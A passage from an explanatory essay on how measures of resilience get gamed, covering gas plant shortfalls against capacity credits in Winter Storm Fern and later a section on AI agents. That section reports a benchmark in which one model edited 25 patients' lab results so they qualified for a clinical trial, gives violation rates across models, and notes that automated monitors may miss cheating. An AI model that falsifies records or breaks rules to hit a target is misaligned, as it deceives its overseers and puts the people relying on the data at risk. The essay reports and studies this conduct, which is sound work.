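| Gas output (MW) | 62,823 | 36,476 | 14,837 |
| Gas output as a share of credit | 82% | 63% | 47% |
| Share of gas capacity out of action | 12% | 7% (same-day outages only) | 25% |
| Wind output as a share of credit | 45% | 280% | 204% |

Goggin concludes that gas plants fell 52,000 MW short across the three regions, while wind and solar exceeded their credit by 17,000 MW. This comparison is unfair to gas, because a gas plant may stand idle when the grid doesn't need it, and its output then understates what it could deliver. Wind farms usually run whenever the wind blows, so their output is a better guide to what they could deliver.

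PJM's figures suggest that many gas plants were idle for that reason. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) puts preliminary outages at 24,273 MW, about 13% of capacity, and reports enough generation for customers, reserves and exports. Power Magazine puts average outages at 18,000 to 19,000 MW. With 12% of gas capacity out, 88% was available, more than the 67% to 78% that PJM credits to the main types of gas plant in its latest auction. Gas also cost more than oil for most of the storm, so plants that switched to oil may appear in the table as missing gas.

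In SPP, recorded outages explain less than half of the gap between gas plants' credit and their output, assuming the plants' full capacity at least equals their credit. Some working plants may have been idle, since RTO Insider reports that SPP had enough power to export as much as 3,500 MW during the storm. Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, is a better test because SPP was cutting off customers, so no working plant should have been idle. Gas plants still produced only 43% of their credit during those cutoffs, according to Goggin's testimony to Congress.

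Goggin also argues in his report that MISO had ample spare capacity throughout Winter Storm Fern and so did not need three ageing coal plants. But when he compares output with credit, he counts spare gas capacity as a failure. MISO was also under some strain, since PJM sold it up to 3,000 MW of emergency power on January 24.

PJM's market monitor makes a stronger criticism of the credits. Its presentation *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) points out that a plant can sell capacity in PJM even if it can't start below 10°F (−12°C), needs 48 hours to start, or has only a day's fuel. In a 2025 survey, plants totaling about 9,000 MW of capacity could not start reliably between 10°F and 20°F.

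PJM got around these limits by ordering plants to start early, before the regular market chose them. It also asked the owners of about 90 oil-fired units, with roughly 5,000 MW of capacity, to save their fuel for later in the cold spell. Over ten days, plants received $805 million on top of what they earned at market prices. Fuel problems knocked out about 1,600 MW at their peak, compared with 9,500 MW in Elliott, and the monitor credits PJM's precautions for the drop. Equipment failures fell proportionally less, from 28,000 to 18,000 MW. So some plants delivered their credited capacity only because PJM intervened, and customers paid for most of that help.

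The storm was also milder than forecasters expected. PJM prepared for demand of 147,000 MW, but demand peaked at about 140,000 MW. James B. Robb, the head of NERC, warned Congress that a larger, colder and longer storm might have ended very differently (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*).

### AI agents that fake the number

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can also game a measure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one task, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, only 30 of whom qualify, and the agent can edit it. One model decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' records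 contained data-entry errors, and changed their lab results so that they qualified.

Li and colleagues told the agent to ensure the result in one version of each task, and only mentioned that much depended on it in another. A panel of other AI models judged what the agents did. Across 12 models, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. An explicit order made little difference to some models. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17.5% of runs with an order and 25% without one, a difference of only three runs out of 40. Models often condemned their own conduct when asked to judge it afterwards, so they had not simply failed to recognise a violation.

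Tests of this kind may also undercount cheating. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the same warning about its review of agents that solved test problems using information they were not supposed to have.

None of these rates predicts how often an agent would falsify a power plant's maintenance records. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some tasks, and only five of the 40 tasks concern logistics, supply chains or industry. They state that their results can't provide incident rates for real use. A linear program that chooses rosters or delivery routes couldn't falsify records because it can't edit the data, but it can still exploit a badly chosen measure.

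Infrastructure planners face a danger when an agent can change the records people use to judge its work. Even rare cheating would then matter. If an agent falsified 1% of its reports, independently of one another, a batch of 200 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one false report. Planners can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent read-only access to meter and inspection data.

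### Making measures harder to game

Unannounced drills remove the advantage of preparing only for the day of a test. PJM could order a few plants to start without warning on the first very cold morning of winter. Suppose it costs an owner $5,000 per megawatt a year to stay ready, and each plant has a 10% chance of a drill in a given year. The fine for failing must then exceed $50,000 per megawatt to make staying ready worth the cost. A drill in October would be cheaper and safer, but it would show little about whether a plant's pipes will freeze in winter.

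Paying plants for their performance in real emergencies comes closest to rewarding what people want, because the payment depends on the metered power they delivered when customers needed it. The rules must still excuse plants that the grid operator told to stay idle. Penalties for failing to deliver can also be large enough to influence owners. According to Utility Dive, PJM's penalties after Winter Storm Elliott came to 83% of the penalized plants' capacity payments for the year, before a settlement reduced the penalties. But an owner who expects to sell a plant within five years may never face such a storm. Drills can happen every winter, so they are better at influencing these owners.

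Adding measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. The Basel score already combines about a dozen indicators, but banks could reduce many of them together because they were measured on the same date. Hospital targets could combine waiting times with death rates and cancelled operations. A hospital that cancelled operations to shorten its emergency waits would then improve one figure and worsen another.

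Planners can also keep a measure out of the objective and use it only for checking. A hospital might use a program to minimize cost under its usual rules, then test the roster against an epidemic scenario left out of the optimization. The check stops working if the hospital keeps generating rosters until one passes. If a bad roster has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad rosters will pass. The hospital should limit the number of attempts and change the test after each failure. It should also not tie managers' bonuses to the result, because that would turn the check into another target.

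### Is optimization itself at fault?

The gaming of resilience measures gives some support to the view that optimization itself removes slack. Every measure of resilience differs somewhat from resilience itself, and the more thoroughly a firm searches for ways to improve its score, the more likely it is to find some that don't make it more resilient. Adding a measure of resilience to the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will be able to cope with a shock.

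But the banks and hospitals were responding to targets set by others. A bank that shrinks in December is pursuing its own profits, and the regulator's score is an obstacle to that. If the bank's owners bore the whole cost of its failure, they would gain nothing by making it look safer than it was. This fits the omission and pressure views better, because the problem comes from losses that fall on other people.

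That explanation doesn't apply to the AI agent in the clinical trial, which had no profits to protect. No one had left the rule out either, since its instructions were to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. A written constraint is evidently not enough if the agent can ignore it.

Even so, a capable agent does not have to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations on the same tasks under the same pressure, although with so few scenarios its true rate could be as high as about 9%. Among the nine product families that Li and colleagues compared, newer models had a higher violation rate than their predecessors in four and a lower rate in five.
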